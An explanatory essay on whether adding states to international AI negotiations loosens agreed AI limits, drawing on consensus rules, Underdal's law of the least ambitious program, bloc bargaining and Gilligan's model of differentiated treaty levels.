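# Does Adding Countries to AI Negotiations Weaken the Limits They Agree?

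## AI limits, consensus and the depth of an agreement

An AI limit is a stated level of computing power, capability or behaviour at which a duty begins or a prohibition applies. It is also called a threshold or, when the rule is an outright ban, a red line. Such limits already exist in European law and in the policies of some AI companies, and since 2023 governments have been discussing AI safety in forums that could one day set limits for many countries at once. Many scholars of international relations would expect little from such talks. They usually predict that when many parties must all agree, they settle for what the most reluctant will accept, so each additional country adds to the risk of a weak result. But most countries have no company that builds the most capable AI models, and they would share in the harm if such a model caused a catastrophe. They may well want tighter limits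 than the countries whose companies profit from building these models.

### Limits by computing power and by capability

The European Union's AI Act contains a limit based on computing power, measured in basic arithmetic steps called floating-point operations. The total number used in training is a rough measure of how much went into a model. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, as the text stood in July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. A model with such capabilities counts as a systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The European Commission can also put a model below the figure in this class, and it must amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. As algorithms improve, companies can reach the same ability with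 fewer operations, so a fixed limit becomes looser without anyone deciding to loosen it.

A limit can also apply to what a model is able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of the American company that makes the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It crosses the higher one when it can replace the few leading specialists whose scarcity now holds back the development of novel weapons. Limits like these target the danger directly, but measuring it is much harder than counting operations, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed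 a threshold.

A limit is stricter when it applies earlier or forbids more. A duty that starts at 10^24 operations is stricter than the European one. A rule that takes effect when a model can help a science graduate is stricter than one that takes effect only when the model can replace a world expert.

### Four ways of being weak

An agreement's strength depends only partly on the number it sets as a threshold. That number may be too high. A duty that began at 10^30 training operations, a hundred thousand times the European figure, would apply to no company now training models. The wording may be vague, as when governments promise to take care with "dangerous" systems but each decides which systems are dangerous. The duty may not be legally binding. Or nobody may be able to check compliance, because training happens inside private data centres and the agreement gives inspectors no right to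 examine them.

An agreement can have one of these weaknesses without the others. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rated international agreements on obligation (whether the rule is legally binding), precision (whether it defines the required conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it), and argued that each can vary independently. They treated the stringency of the content separately, since a declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a treaty. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly non-binding. The Vienna ozone convention of 1985 was binding but consisted mostly of general exhortations, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, makes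 similar distinctions, treats monitoring as a separate feature, and observes that some agreements create no review structure.

Negotiators who cannot agree on a number for an AI limit can compromise on other terms. They could keep a limit of 10^25 but make it voluntary, or keep it binding but drop the inspections. Anyone who compared only the figures in two agreements would miss this weakening.

### Breadth, depth and coverage

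Breadth is the number of states that take part in an agreement. Depth is how much the agreement changes what its members do, compared with what they would have done without it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defined depth this way in reply to colleagues who were impressed by how faithfully states keep their treaties. It compared states to a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals but can still play with few mistakes if it switches from Mahler to Haydn. States can likewise keep a clean record by signing treaties that require little of them.

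Measuring an agreement's depth requires estimating what would have happened without it. When there is no better estimate, Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing or the trend before it. For AI, the choice between those baselines could determine whether an agreement counts as deep. A cap at the size of today's largest training run is shallow compared with the status quo, since no company would have to cut back, but deep compared with a trend of ever larger runs.

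Deeper agreements are also harder to enforce. In the same authors' model of two states that start with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States can only retaliate against cheating that they detect, so a deep AI limit that nobody could check would presumably be even harder to enforce.

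One agreement can be deep for some members and shallow for others. Developer states, chiefly the United States and China, are those whose companies build the most capable AI models. All other countries are non-developer states, whatever their income, including both Norway and Niger. A government with no company near 10^25 operations can accept that limit without changing anything at home. Raustiala suspects that in most treaties powerful states shape the commitments to their liking and leave the deeper changes to weaker ones, and that states facing especially deep commitments are less likely to take part. A cap on frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, would reverse the usual distribution by placing the deepest commitments on the two most powerful negotiators.

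Breadth is therefore a poor guide to coverage, the share of the regulated activity that takes place in states bound by the agreement. A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier AI development, while a treaty among 190 other countries would cover very little. Each of the two is probably an indispensable party, a state without which the agreement would not come about or would be pointless. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that hopes for any global approach to safety rest on the two countries.

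Governments could now negotiate AI limits in forums ranging from two members to 193. In September 2026, the United States and China held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls their first AI dialogue. They then agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Small groups of mostly rich countries work on AI through the G7 and the OECD, though both have opened some of their AI commitments to non-members. A series of AI summits, hosted so far by the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India, has drawn larger and changing groups. Natorski (2025),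 in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts 28 participants behind the first summit's declaration and more than 60 countries behind the third's. He also finds that companies and civil society groups attend most of these forums, but that states keep the decisive say over agenda, text and implementation. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's main strength, the legitimacy it gains by including every country, is also its main difficulty, because including every country makes agreement on substance harder.

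### Consensus, and what it does not decide

A decision passes by consensus if no participating state formally objects, whereas a majority vote can override objections. Instead of calling a vote, the chair announces that the meeting seems ready to adopt a text, and the text is adopted if no delegation protests. In a note on its working methods, UNCITRAL (2007), the United Nations commission on international trade law, distinguishes consensus from unanimity, in which states vote and none votes against. A government that dislikes the substance of a text can record its reservations and still let it pass, as France did in the commission over a draft convention on bills of exchange. The most reluctant state's power under consensus therefore depends on what it will tolerate, and it may tolerate rather more than it would choose.

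The effect of an objection depends on the body's rules. In most United Nations organs, any member can end a consensus by asking for a vote. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for organisers of student conferences, points out that one state can do this to the other 192. But the objector may then lose the vote. An objection is a true veto only where the rules require every decision to be made by consensus, and UNCITRAL repeats the warning that any one participant can then "hold the others to ransom". The difference is less clear in practice because bodies that can vote often choose not to. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has a vote, adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus. By 2007, UNCITRAL had held only one formal vote, on a procedural motion about moving its secretariat to Vienna.

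Adopting a treaty's text settles only its wording. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), all the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses another rule. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to be bound, which each state does separately by signature, ratification, accession or another agreed means. Unless the treaty rules it out, a state may join with a reservation that exempts it from a particular clause, so long as the exemption does not defeat the treaty's purpose. General Assembly resolutions on matters like AI are only recommendations, and passing one by consensus gives it no extra legal force.

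A two-thirds majority at a conference could write a strict AI limit into a treaty over the objections of the United States or China, but could not make either of them obey it. As Gilligan (2004) notes in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, states can refuse to sign, whereas legislative districts must live with a vote they lose.

### Two opposed expectations

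Procedural loosening is the weakening of a limit by the decision rule and the number of parties. Gilligan calls the underlying idea common: add a particular state, and the other members must cooperate less than they would have without it. His example is the European Community, which began with six members partly because other governments in Western Europe were unwilling to integrate as far. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

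1. The negotiating states decide by consensus.
2. Under consensus the least ambitious party, the participating state that will accept only the least demanding agreement, sets the ceiling on how strict the limit can be.
3. The states added to the talks include some that are less ambitious than any state already there.
4. Therefore adding states loosens the limit.

The argument is valid only if three assumptions hold. The first is that the limit is common, meaning one rule set at the same level for every member. If duties differed between members, a reluctant state could take on a light duty without weakening the others' duties. The second is that the reluctant state can accept the default outcome, which is whatever applies if the negotiators fail to agree. The third is that the other states are unwilling to go ahead without it.

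Even if all of that is true, the effect of adding countries depends largely on which ones are already negotiating. Suppose the strictest thresholds at which three states will accept duties are 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations. Under consensus, they will agree on 10^27, the loosest of the three. A fourth state that would accept 10^24 does not change the threshold, while one that insists on 10^28 raises it tenfold. If the United States or China is already more reluctant than any newcomer would be, another hundred countries could join without loosening the limit.

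Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, describe a widespread assumption among scholars that shallow agreements attract more countries, which they think is too simple because depth has several dimensions. That assumption is about which states join a finished text, whereas loosening happens while states are still writing it. Either effect would produce large, shallow treaties, so we cannot tell from a record of such treaties alone which one occurred.

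Preference-driven tightening is the opposite expectation, that the limit grows stricter because the added states want it stricter. A non-developer state has no leading AI company to protect and would still suffer from a pandemic started with a model's help. But it may also fear being shut out of a useful technology, which could lead it to prefer a looser limit. Wanting a strict limit is also not enough to get one. Under consensus any state can block a text, so an ambitious state can reject one it considers too loose. If the default outcome is no shared limit, however, blocking produces the result that the least ambitious party minds least.

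## Why consensus favours the least ambitious party

The usual explanation for this advantage is what researchers now call the law of the least ambitious program, which the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed in a 1980 book about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. If governments can regulate something only when every significant party agrees, and they consider the regulation purely on its merits, they will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) reconstructs the argument and describes several conditions under which it fails.

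### Underdal's law

Underdal assumed that an international decision normally needs the consent of every state it will apply to, that governments choose their positions by comparing the consequences they expect from each option, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses. The law follows from these assumptions. A government that expects to lose from a measure will refuse it, even if every other government would gain a great deal, and a single refusal blocks the measure. The agreement can therefore be only as demanding as the least willing government will accept.

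Underdal knew that these assumptions simplify. Arguments, payments and political pressure can all move a reluctant government, but the law applies only when governments consider a regulation on its merits. Even so, he thought international politics favours the opponents of new collective action, because supporters have to win everyone over, while most opponents need only withhold their consent.

In 1998 he narrowed the claim, arguing that only an indispensable party, which he called pivotal, has a real veto. Any other state can stay out of an agreement but cannot stop it. Hovi and Sprinz observe that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force after the United States had repudiated it. For AI, the revision reduces the countries that could weaken an international limit from any of 193 under the 1980 version to probably only the United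 States and China.

Hovi and Sprinz judge how ambitious a proposal is by how much cooperation it involves, such as stricter rules or more parties, rather than by how far it departs from the present situation. By that standard, a proposal to abolish an existing AI limit would be unambitious, however radical it was.

### Two theories that favour the status quo

Underdal's law resembles two other theories about unanimous decisions, and scholars sometimes treat all three as one. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, compared West Germany's federal system with the European Community. In both, the central authority could act only with the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of member governments. Scharpf argued that the effect of this rule depends on what happens when they do not agree. When governments first set up a common system, failure leaves each of them free to act alone, the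 situation Underdal had in mind. Once the system is running and members cannot easily leave, failure leaves the existing common policy in place, and a single member that prefers it can block any change. Scharpf's main European example was the common agricultural policy, which was widely thought a failure by the 1980s but kept paying farmers to produce surpluses.

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) developed a more general theory for comparing political systems. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Greece has one such institution for ordinary laws, its parliament, while the United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change with more veto players or wider differences between their views. In an international body where any member can block a decision,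 every member government is a veto player.

The difference matters in practice once a rule exists. If several countries have already agreed on an AI limit, and one now wants it looser while another wants it stricter, Scharpf and Tsebelis would both expect the limit to stay where it is, even though the least ambitious country wants it loosened. Underdal's law describes the earlier stage, when governments are negotiating their first common rule. International negotiations on frontier AI limits are still at that stage, so his law is the better guide for now.

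### The lowest maximum sets the ceiling

A simple model makes the law precise. Take a strictness scale that runs from 0, meaning no international limit, to 10, meaning a complete ban on training more capable models. Each state has a maximum, the strictest limit that it would accept rather than have no agreement. Two developer states have maximums of 3 and 5. Both accept any limit up to 3, and above 3 the more reluctant one objects, so under consensus they can agree on 3 at most. For n states with maximums m₁, m₂, …, mₙ:

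ceiling = min(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ)

Now a third state joins. If its maximum is 8, the ceiling stays at 3, because one founder still won't accept more than that. If its maximum is 4, the ceiling also stays at 3, even though the newcomer is more reluctant than the other founder. If its maximum is 1, the ceiling falls to 1.

Under pure consensus, adding a country can weaken the strictest limit that every state will accept, but never tighten it. It weakens that limit only if the newcomer is less ambitious than every state already present. If one state will accept nothing stricter than 3, a hundred states willing to accept 8 cannot outweigh it. Non-developer states that want tighter AI limits therefore cannot secure them through numbers alone. They would have to get the least ambitious state to accept stricter limits, or reach an agreement without it.

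Tsebelis found a related result about legislatures, which he called absorption. Adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of existing ones does not affect what can change, because any proposal that satisfies the players on both sides also satisfies the one in the middle. In the AI example, the states at 3 and 5 absorb the state at 4.

In 1998, Underdal replaced "all states" with "indispensable states", which makes newcomers matter even less. If only the states at 3 and 5 are indispensable, and they are willing to go ahead without the newcomer at 1, the ceiling stays at 3. They can take the text to a forum where the newcomer has no veto.

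In the model, the popular remedy of excluding states raises the ceiling only if the most reluctant state is among those excluded. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, argued that overcoming Underdal's law means limiting key agreements to the most important countries. In a group at 3, 5 and 8, excluding the state at 8 would leave the ceiling at 3. Excluding the state at 3 would raise it to 5, but if that state is the United States or China, the agreement would lose much of its coverage. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, describes the same difficulty with the Kyoto Protocol, which bound a smaller group of supposedly more ambitious countries, while most of the growth in emissions came from the others.

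The model leaves out the power of strict newcomers to refuse a text they consider too weak. Suppose the state at 8 regards any limit below 4 as worse than no agreement. Then no limit satisfies everyone, and the talks fail, whereas the original two states would have settled on 3. Something similar happened in August 2025 at the Geneva negotiations on a treaty against plastic pollution. RIFS (2025), a research institute in Potsdam, partly blamed consensus, because it allowed individual states to block ambitious proposals that a clear majority supported. But according to Dialogue Earth's *After Geneva, how can the world salvage a plastics deal*, more than 100 countries rejected a draft that the United Kingdom called the "lowest common denominator" and the European Union said fell short of the minimum needed. The ceiling is therefore the strictest limit that consensus allows, but states may still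 fail to agree on any limit.

### The effect of numbers

Hovi and Sprinz point out that the number of parties is not part of Underdal's law. One reluctant state limits how ambitious an agreement can be just as much in a group of three as in a group of two hundred. Numbers matter because a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member.

Probability gives a rough idea of how much they could matter. Suppose that each state's maximum is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The chance that one state's maximum is above some level x is 1 − x, so the chance that all n states are above it is (1 − x)ⁿ. Adding up these chances over every level from 0 to 1 gives the expected ceiling:

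expected minimum = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 1)

The ceiling is 0.33 for 2 states, 0.048 for 20 states, and 0.005 for 193 states, the membership of the United Nations. The average state is equally ambitious in each group, with a maximum of 0.5. The ceiling falls only because more draws produce a lower minimum.

On these assumptions, most of the fall in the expected ceiling has happened by the time a forum has twenty varied members. Going from 2 states to 20 lowers the expected ceiling by about 0.29. Adding the other 173 lowers it by only 0.04 more, though that is still about nine-tenths of what remained. The chance that the latest state to join is the most reluctant so far is one in three for the third state and one in 193 for the last.

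Suppose that nearly every state likes a proposal, and that each has only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, whether from conviction or because of an unrelated quarrel. The chance that none of n states objects is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one objection is about 2 per cent with 2 states, 18 per cent with 20, and 86 per cent with 193.

Both results depend on their assumptions. The uniform draw is quite harsh because it implies that a few countries would refuse almost any limit. If no country's maximum were below 0.3, the expected ceiling for 193 states would be just over 0.30, not 0.005. The draw also treats developer and non-developer states alike, although a developer state may already be the most reluctant. In Underdal's 1998 version, n should count only the indispensable parties, so it may stay at 2 however many countries attend.

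Larger groups may also take longer to agree, even when everyone would gain from agreeing at once. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) modelled players who divide a fixed sum. Before each round, each player can vow to reject any offer below a chosen share, but a vow holds only with a certain probability. This is much like a government promising its voters that it will make no concessions, when new information may later give it an excuse to back down. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the toughest possible vow and hopes the others' vows will fail, which delays agreement. An equilibrium without delay exists only if vows are likely enough to hold, and the probability required rises with the number of players.

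The delay disappears if the players need the consent of all but one. The proposer can then leave out the most demanding player, so the players compete to demand less. The model is about dividing money, and by design it excludes cases where one player's decision harms another. An AI limit is not a fixed sum, and a reluctant state might suffer from the same catastrophe as everyone else. Still, the model gives a reason for large consensus talks to drag on regardless of how strict anyone wants the limit to be, and there is no limit until the talks end.

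### States that negotiate in blocs

The probability calculations treat each state's position as independent, but in large negotiations states often speak through groups. *Party Groupings*, a guide from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), lists 16 official negotiating groups, including an African Group of 54 countries. If 193 states behaved as 16 blocs of equal size, each with a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the probability of at least one objection would fall from 86 to 15 per cent, and the expected ceiling would rise from 0.005 to 0.059.

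But each state would object just as often as before. There would be fewer objections in total, and each would come from about a dozen countries at once, which are presumably harder to persuade than a single government.

Real blocs are also less united than this. *Institutional Roots of International Alliances* (Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen) tested how far members of climate groups take similar positions, using a language-processing method to compare their national statements at the annual conferences from 2010 to 2016. Statements from developed countries were fairly similar to one another, as were those within small groups of developing countries that are highly vulnerable to climate change. Statements from developing countries as a whole varied more, and the paper found no sign that alliances between rich and poor countries took similar positions. The method mostly detects whether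 governments raise the same topics, which is weaker evidence of unity than agreement on what to do would be. The results still suggest that a few groups might reasonably count as one state in the calculation, and that the developing world as a whole should not.

Negotiating in blocs leads to stricter limits only when each bloc's members already agree, or when they choose their position by some method other than consensus. If each bloc decides by consensus, its most reluctant member sets its position, and the most reluctant bloc then sets the limit for everyone. The most reluctant state overall therefore sets the limit, just as it would if all the states negotiated separately.

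Castro (2020), in *National interests and coalition positions on climate change*, argues that mixed coalitions tend to adopt the preferences of their strongest members. Her case is the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group founded in 2012 that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia alongside poorer countries such as Bolivia and Sudan. If she is right, a bloc's position can hide some members' willingness to accept stricter limits as easily as it can hide others' reluctance. Non-developer states that joined an AI bloc led by China might support China's preferred limit when they would have accepted a stricter one. Castro also expects members who feel unrepresented to speak for themselves or form smaller groups. Under consensus, they can still object after their bloc has approved a limit.

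### Whose proposal comes last

The least ambitious party does not always get its favourite outcome, even when it has a veto. Hovi and Sprinz show this with an example in which only the order of proposals changes. States A and B each propose a reform, and A's is more ambitious. Each state prefers its own proposal, but both prefer either reform to the status quo. Each has a veto, and neither can credibly threaten to walk away.

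The state whose proposal comes up last gets what it wants. If A's proposal comes up first, B vetoes it, knowing that only B's proposal will then remain and that A will accept it to avoid getting nothing. The weaker reform passes, as Underdal's work would suggest. If B's proposal comes up first, A vetoes it for the same reason, and B has to accept the stronger reform.

The example is compatible with the ceiling in the earlier model. Suppose A wants a limit of 5, and B wants 3 but would accept anything up to 6 rather than have no limit. Consensus allows 6 at most. B gets 3 if its proposal comes last, and A gets 5 if its own does. The example is therefore consistent with Underdal's law as he worded it, which concerns only what the least enthusiastic party will accept, but it refutes the stronger claim that the weakest proposal on the table must win. Because a state may tolerate a stricter limit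 than it wants, skilful negotiation can change the outcome, and whoever controls the agenda can get any limit from 3 to 6.

It is harder to judge how much of that room exists in practice. The argument holds only if both states know the order in advance and are sure that a rejected proposal will not return. Delegates in a consensus negotiation can usually revive old language, which weakens the advantage of going last. A chair who presents a compromise text on the final night, when nobody has time to draft another, probably comes closest to A's position in the favourable case.

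### Paying or isolating the reluctant

Other governments can also try to raise a reluctant state's maximum, most directly by paying it. Before 1911, four countries were competing for the same fur seals. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, credit the success of that year's treaty to Russia and the United States paying Canada and Japan to stop their harvests completely. The four might otherwise have tried to trade promises of restraint. Scharpf also expected the founders of a common system to "bribe" governments that had no interest in joining.

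Paying reluctant states to agree becomes more expensive as their number grows. In a group with maximums of 1, 3, 5 and 8, paying the most reluctant state can raise the ceiling from 1 to 3. To get from 3 to 5, the others must pay two states, and both now know what their consent is worth. Scharpf notes that governments may be tempted to hide their real preferences to extract concessions. He thought this a minor problem in the European Community, where there were few governments and their interests were easy to read, so it could be a bigger problem among 193 states. The costs can also build up over time. In Scharpf's German example, the federal government often had to buy regional governments' support for national policies, and its share of total public revenue fell from 53 per cent in 1970 to 48 per cent in 1983.

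In AI negotiations, a developer state could perhaps win over a hesitant non-developer by offering it access to models or chips. It is much less clear what non-developers could offer the United States or China in exchange for slowing down.

A cheaper approach is to compensate the objector's allies. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated its Large Combustion Plant Directive, on pollution from power stations and similar plants, under a unanimity rule. The United Kingdom was the least ambitious member and at first had allies. Other governments compensated those allies until the United Kingdom was isolated. It then accepted the directive, although it could legally have kept refusing. Hovi and Sprinz think that an isolated country's willingness to persist is crucial in an institution like the European Union, where the same governments meet constantly and need one another's votes on other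 subjects.

Isolation did not work when the same governments discussed catalytic converters for cars later in the decade. Talks stalled over the rules for small cars because the coalition of reluctant countries was large enough to hold out. An ambitious rule required, among other things, a change from unanimity to majority voting.

The two cases suggest that an objector is weak when it stands alone and needs the other negotiators for something else. A small country that objected to an AI limit to win an unrelated favour would be fairly easy to isolate, but the United States and China would not be, because they are indispensable to an agreement. A bloc of a dozen countries would fall somewhere in between. Isolation is therefore most likely to work on states whose consent matters least, which helps with stray objections in a forum of 193 states but much less with the reluctance of a developer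 state.

### How often states decide by consensus

This matters only if states use consensus or unanimity. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures on environmental agreements from a database that Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn analysed. The database separates the formal decision rules in treaties from what members do in practice, and can record more than one rule for the same part of an agreement.

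| Decision rule | Formal rules (1,634 entries) | In practice (1,291 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 27% | 21% |
| Consensus | 20% | 58% |
| Qualified majority | 22% | 8% |
| Simple majority | 3% | 1% |
| Other weighted or unweighted voting | 3% | 0% |
| Right to opt out or file an objection | 10% | 7% |
| No decision rule | 14% | 3% |

Unanimity and consensus together account for 47 per cent of the formal rules and 79 per cent of practice. The increase comes entirely from consensus, since unanimity is slightly less common in practice. Qualified majorities, which require more than half the votes and often two-thirds or three-quarters, fall from 22 per cent to 8.

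Hovi and Sprinz present the table partly to show that other rules exist, and the 47 per cent figure supports that point. The 79 per cent figure is better evidence for Underdal, but it probably overstates the power of reluctant states, since some of these bodies could still have overridden an objection by voting. Both figures also come from environmental agreements before 2006, and AI negotiators could choose other rules.

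Adding states could eventually weaken the unanimity rule that makes adding them risky. Scharpf thought that unanimity was a sensible rule for a small group of cautious governments making uniform regulations, but that a very large group might not adopt it, because getting everyone to agree would be too difficult. The plastics negotiations are discouraging on this point. When countries met in Paris in May 2023 to start work on the text, Dialogue Earth reports, Saudi Arabia challenged the standard procedure that would have allowed a vote, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China. Two years later the talks were still trying to reach consensus.

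## One common limit or different duties for different states

The most reluctant state can hold everyone else back only if every member has to accept the same limit. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission levels for different countries, so a country that wanted a high level for itself did not need to raise anyone else's. Gilligan argues that the supposed trade-off between breadth and depth disappears without the assumption that all members share one level. If he is right, the effect of adding states to AI negotiations depends heavily on whether negotiators set one limit for all or different duties for different states.

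### Voting on one policy for everyone

In 1998, two years after they defined depth, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published a model in which the members of an organisation vote on one policy for all of them. Gilligan illustrates it with eleven states that discharge pollution into the same body of water, numbered from the state that prefers the least pollution to the one that prefers the most. Under majority voting, the members end up with the level that the middle member prefers, because it beats any other level in a straight vote. If all eleven states belong, that is state 6's preferred level. If only states 1 to 5 belong, it is state 3's, which is much stricter. The original model required a two-thirds majority, but the argument is the same.

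Strict newcomers have more influence under voting than under consensus, where they can never raise the ceiling. Suppose six states stricter than state 1 join the original eleven. The middle member of the seventeen is now state 3, so the large group adopts the same level that the small club would have chosen. With voting, a common limit can become stricter or looser as membership grows, depending on who joins.

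Total pollution could be higher under a small club than under the weaker rule that covers everyone, because states 6 to 11 stay outside the club and pollute as they like. The model therefore does not prove that a small club is better for the water, but it is the basis for the advice to start with a few committed states and admit others later. Oddly, the model also implies that states 1 and 2 could increase their pollution to state 3's level and still comply.

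Voting poorly describes how states make treaties, because a state that loses the vote can decline to sign. Gilligan therefore replaces voting with bargaining and lets each state have its own policy level.

### A separate level for each state

In Gilligan's model, every state has an ideal level of pollution for itself and would like all the others to emit nothing. Its loss is the square of the gap between its actual and ideal levels, plus the squares of all the other states' levels. Without a treaty each state simply pollutes at its ideal level, and all of them are worse off than they need to be. The negotiation then runs as follows:

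1. Chance selects one state as the proposer.
2. The proposer names the states it wants to invite and a level for each of them, including itself.
3. Every invited state accepts or refuses. If one refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and chance selects a proposer again.
4. Once all have accepted, the treaty takes effect. If a member exceeds its level, the others return to their old levels for a fixed number of periods before they resume cooperation.

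The proposer wants the others to cut as much as possible, but it faces two constraints. Each invited state must do at least as well by accepting as by waiting for the next proposal, and at least as well by obeying the treaty as by cheating and being punished. The proposer gives each state just enough to satisfy whichever constraint is harder to meet. In equilibrium, it invites every state, and all accept the first proposal.

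When consent is the harder constraint for everyone, as it is in the numerical example below, the levels are:

proposer's level = z₁ / (1 + L)

level of any other member j = λⱼzⱼ / (1 + L)

Here z is a state's ideal level, λ measures how much the need to win that state's agreement constrains the proposer, and L is the sum of λ over every member except the proposer. A state that is comfortable without a treaty has a high λ and has to cut less. If a state would sign almost anything, its λ is zero and the proposer sets that state's level at zero.

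The trade-off disappears because an extra member lets the proposer demand deeper cuts from the others. Suppose four states have a treaty and a fifth agrees to cut its pollution slightly. The existing members now benefit more than they needed to in order to sign. The proposer can use this slack to raise its own pollution level or to demand deeper cuts from the others. Demanding deeper cuts is more productive, because there are several other states and each one's cut also benefits the rest. That creates more slack, which the proposer can use in the same way. Gilligan proves that adding a member never raises the level of any existing member other than the proposer.

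### The five-state example

In his example, states 1 to 4 each have an ideal level of 1, and state 5, the heavy polluter, has an ideal level of 2. State 1 proposes the treaty. Each state is equally likely to be chosen as proposer and values the next period at 98 per cent of the present one. The published results compare a treaty among all five states with one that leaves out state 5. The first column follows from the ideal levels.

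| Pollution level | No treaty | All five states | State 5 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (proposer) | 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| State 5 | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| World total | 6 | 2.182 | 3.465 |

Including state 5, the worst polluter, lowers the world total by more than a third. Some of that is state 5's own reduction, but states 2, 3 and 4 also go from 0.333 down to 0.11. State 5 is reluctant and has to cut its pollution by only about a third, while these three cut theirs by nearly nine-tenths. They agree because they would be worse off without a treaty. Each would then lose 7 by the model's measure, while state 5 would lose 4, because it suffers only from the pollution of its cleaner neighbours.

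The published levels appear to omit the 1 from the denominators of Gilligan's formulas. If the 1 is restored and his values of λ are kept, the total is about 1.44 with state 5 and 3.00 without it, and states 2 to 4 are at 0.073 and 0.228 respectively. The treaty that includes state 5 still does much better.

In a simpler case, requiring a single level rules out a treaty that different levels would allow. Two states have the same kind of losses, but one has an ideal level of 1 and the other has an ideal level of 10. Without a treaty, the dirtier state loses 1. If both had to adopt the same level, it would lose at least 50, so it would refuse every such treaty. It would also refuse any common cap below 10 that let the cleaner state stay at 1. But it would barely accept a cut from 10 to 9 if the cleaner state went from 1 to 0, and the cleaner state's loss would fall from 100 to 82. Gilligan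 likewise finds that when he requires identical levels in his own model, there may be no treaty that all the states would sign, and the only solution is to exclude those with the highest ideal levels.

### What the model assumes

State 5 would rather be left out of the treaty because, by the published figures, it loses 0.739 inside and only 0.549 outside, where it benefits from the others' cuts and makes none. It joins because of the unanimity rule. If it refuses, nobody cuts anything until the next round, so it can't free ride. Gilligan acknowledges the unanimity rule as a limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state. Most models of environmental agreements do allow free riding. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which some countries form a coalition and the rest stay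 out. The coalition is stable only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

For AI, the unanimity assumption is reasonable for the United States and China, because neither is likely to restrain its companies while the other does nothing. It is much less reasonable for a small country, whose refusal would not stop others from going ahead. Negotiators also cannot count on a looser agreement to bring in free riders. In one version of the model in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (2020), countries decide whether to join and then delegate the choice of emissions to an agent. In that version, less ambitious agreements fail to attract more members.

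The proof also does not cover the proposer's own level, which usually rises as membership grows. In the example, it rises from 0.465 to 0.514 because state 1, the proposer, keeps some of the gain for itself. This hardly matters when the proposer is one of several similar polluters. But in AI negotiations the proposer could easily be the United States or China, and the one level that might loosen would then apply to a large part of the world's frontier AI development.

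Pollution is an imperfect stand-in for AI in other ways too. Gilligan chose a loss function under which cuts by treaty members don't lead other states to pollute more, and he notes that they could under other functions. An AI company outside a treaty might well speed up if its rivals had to slow down. And few governments want other countries to have no advanced AI, since many of them buy AI from abroad.

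### Are real treaties uniform?

Gilligan's historical evidence suggests that the trade-off troubles negotiators mainly when they need a single policy for all members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time, and its founders excluded nobody for being too protectionist. India, one of the most protectionist countries, was an early member. When European governments planned a single currency, by contrast, they argued about whether a "hard core" should go first, and they set strict conditions for joining. The tariff case is weaker support than it looks, because countries can deny tariff cuts to outsiders, whereas his model is about benefits that outsiders receive anyway.

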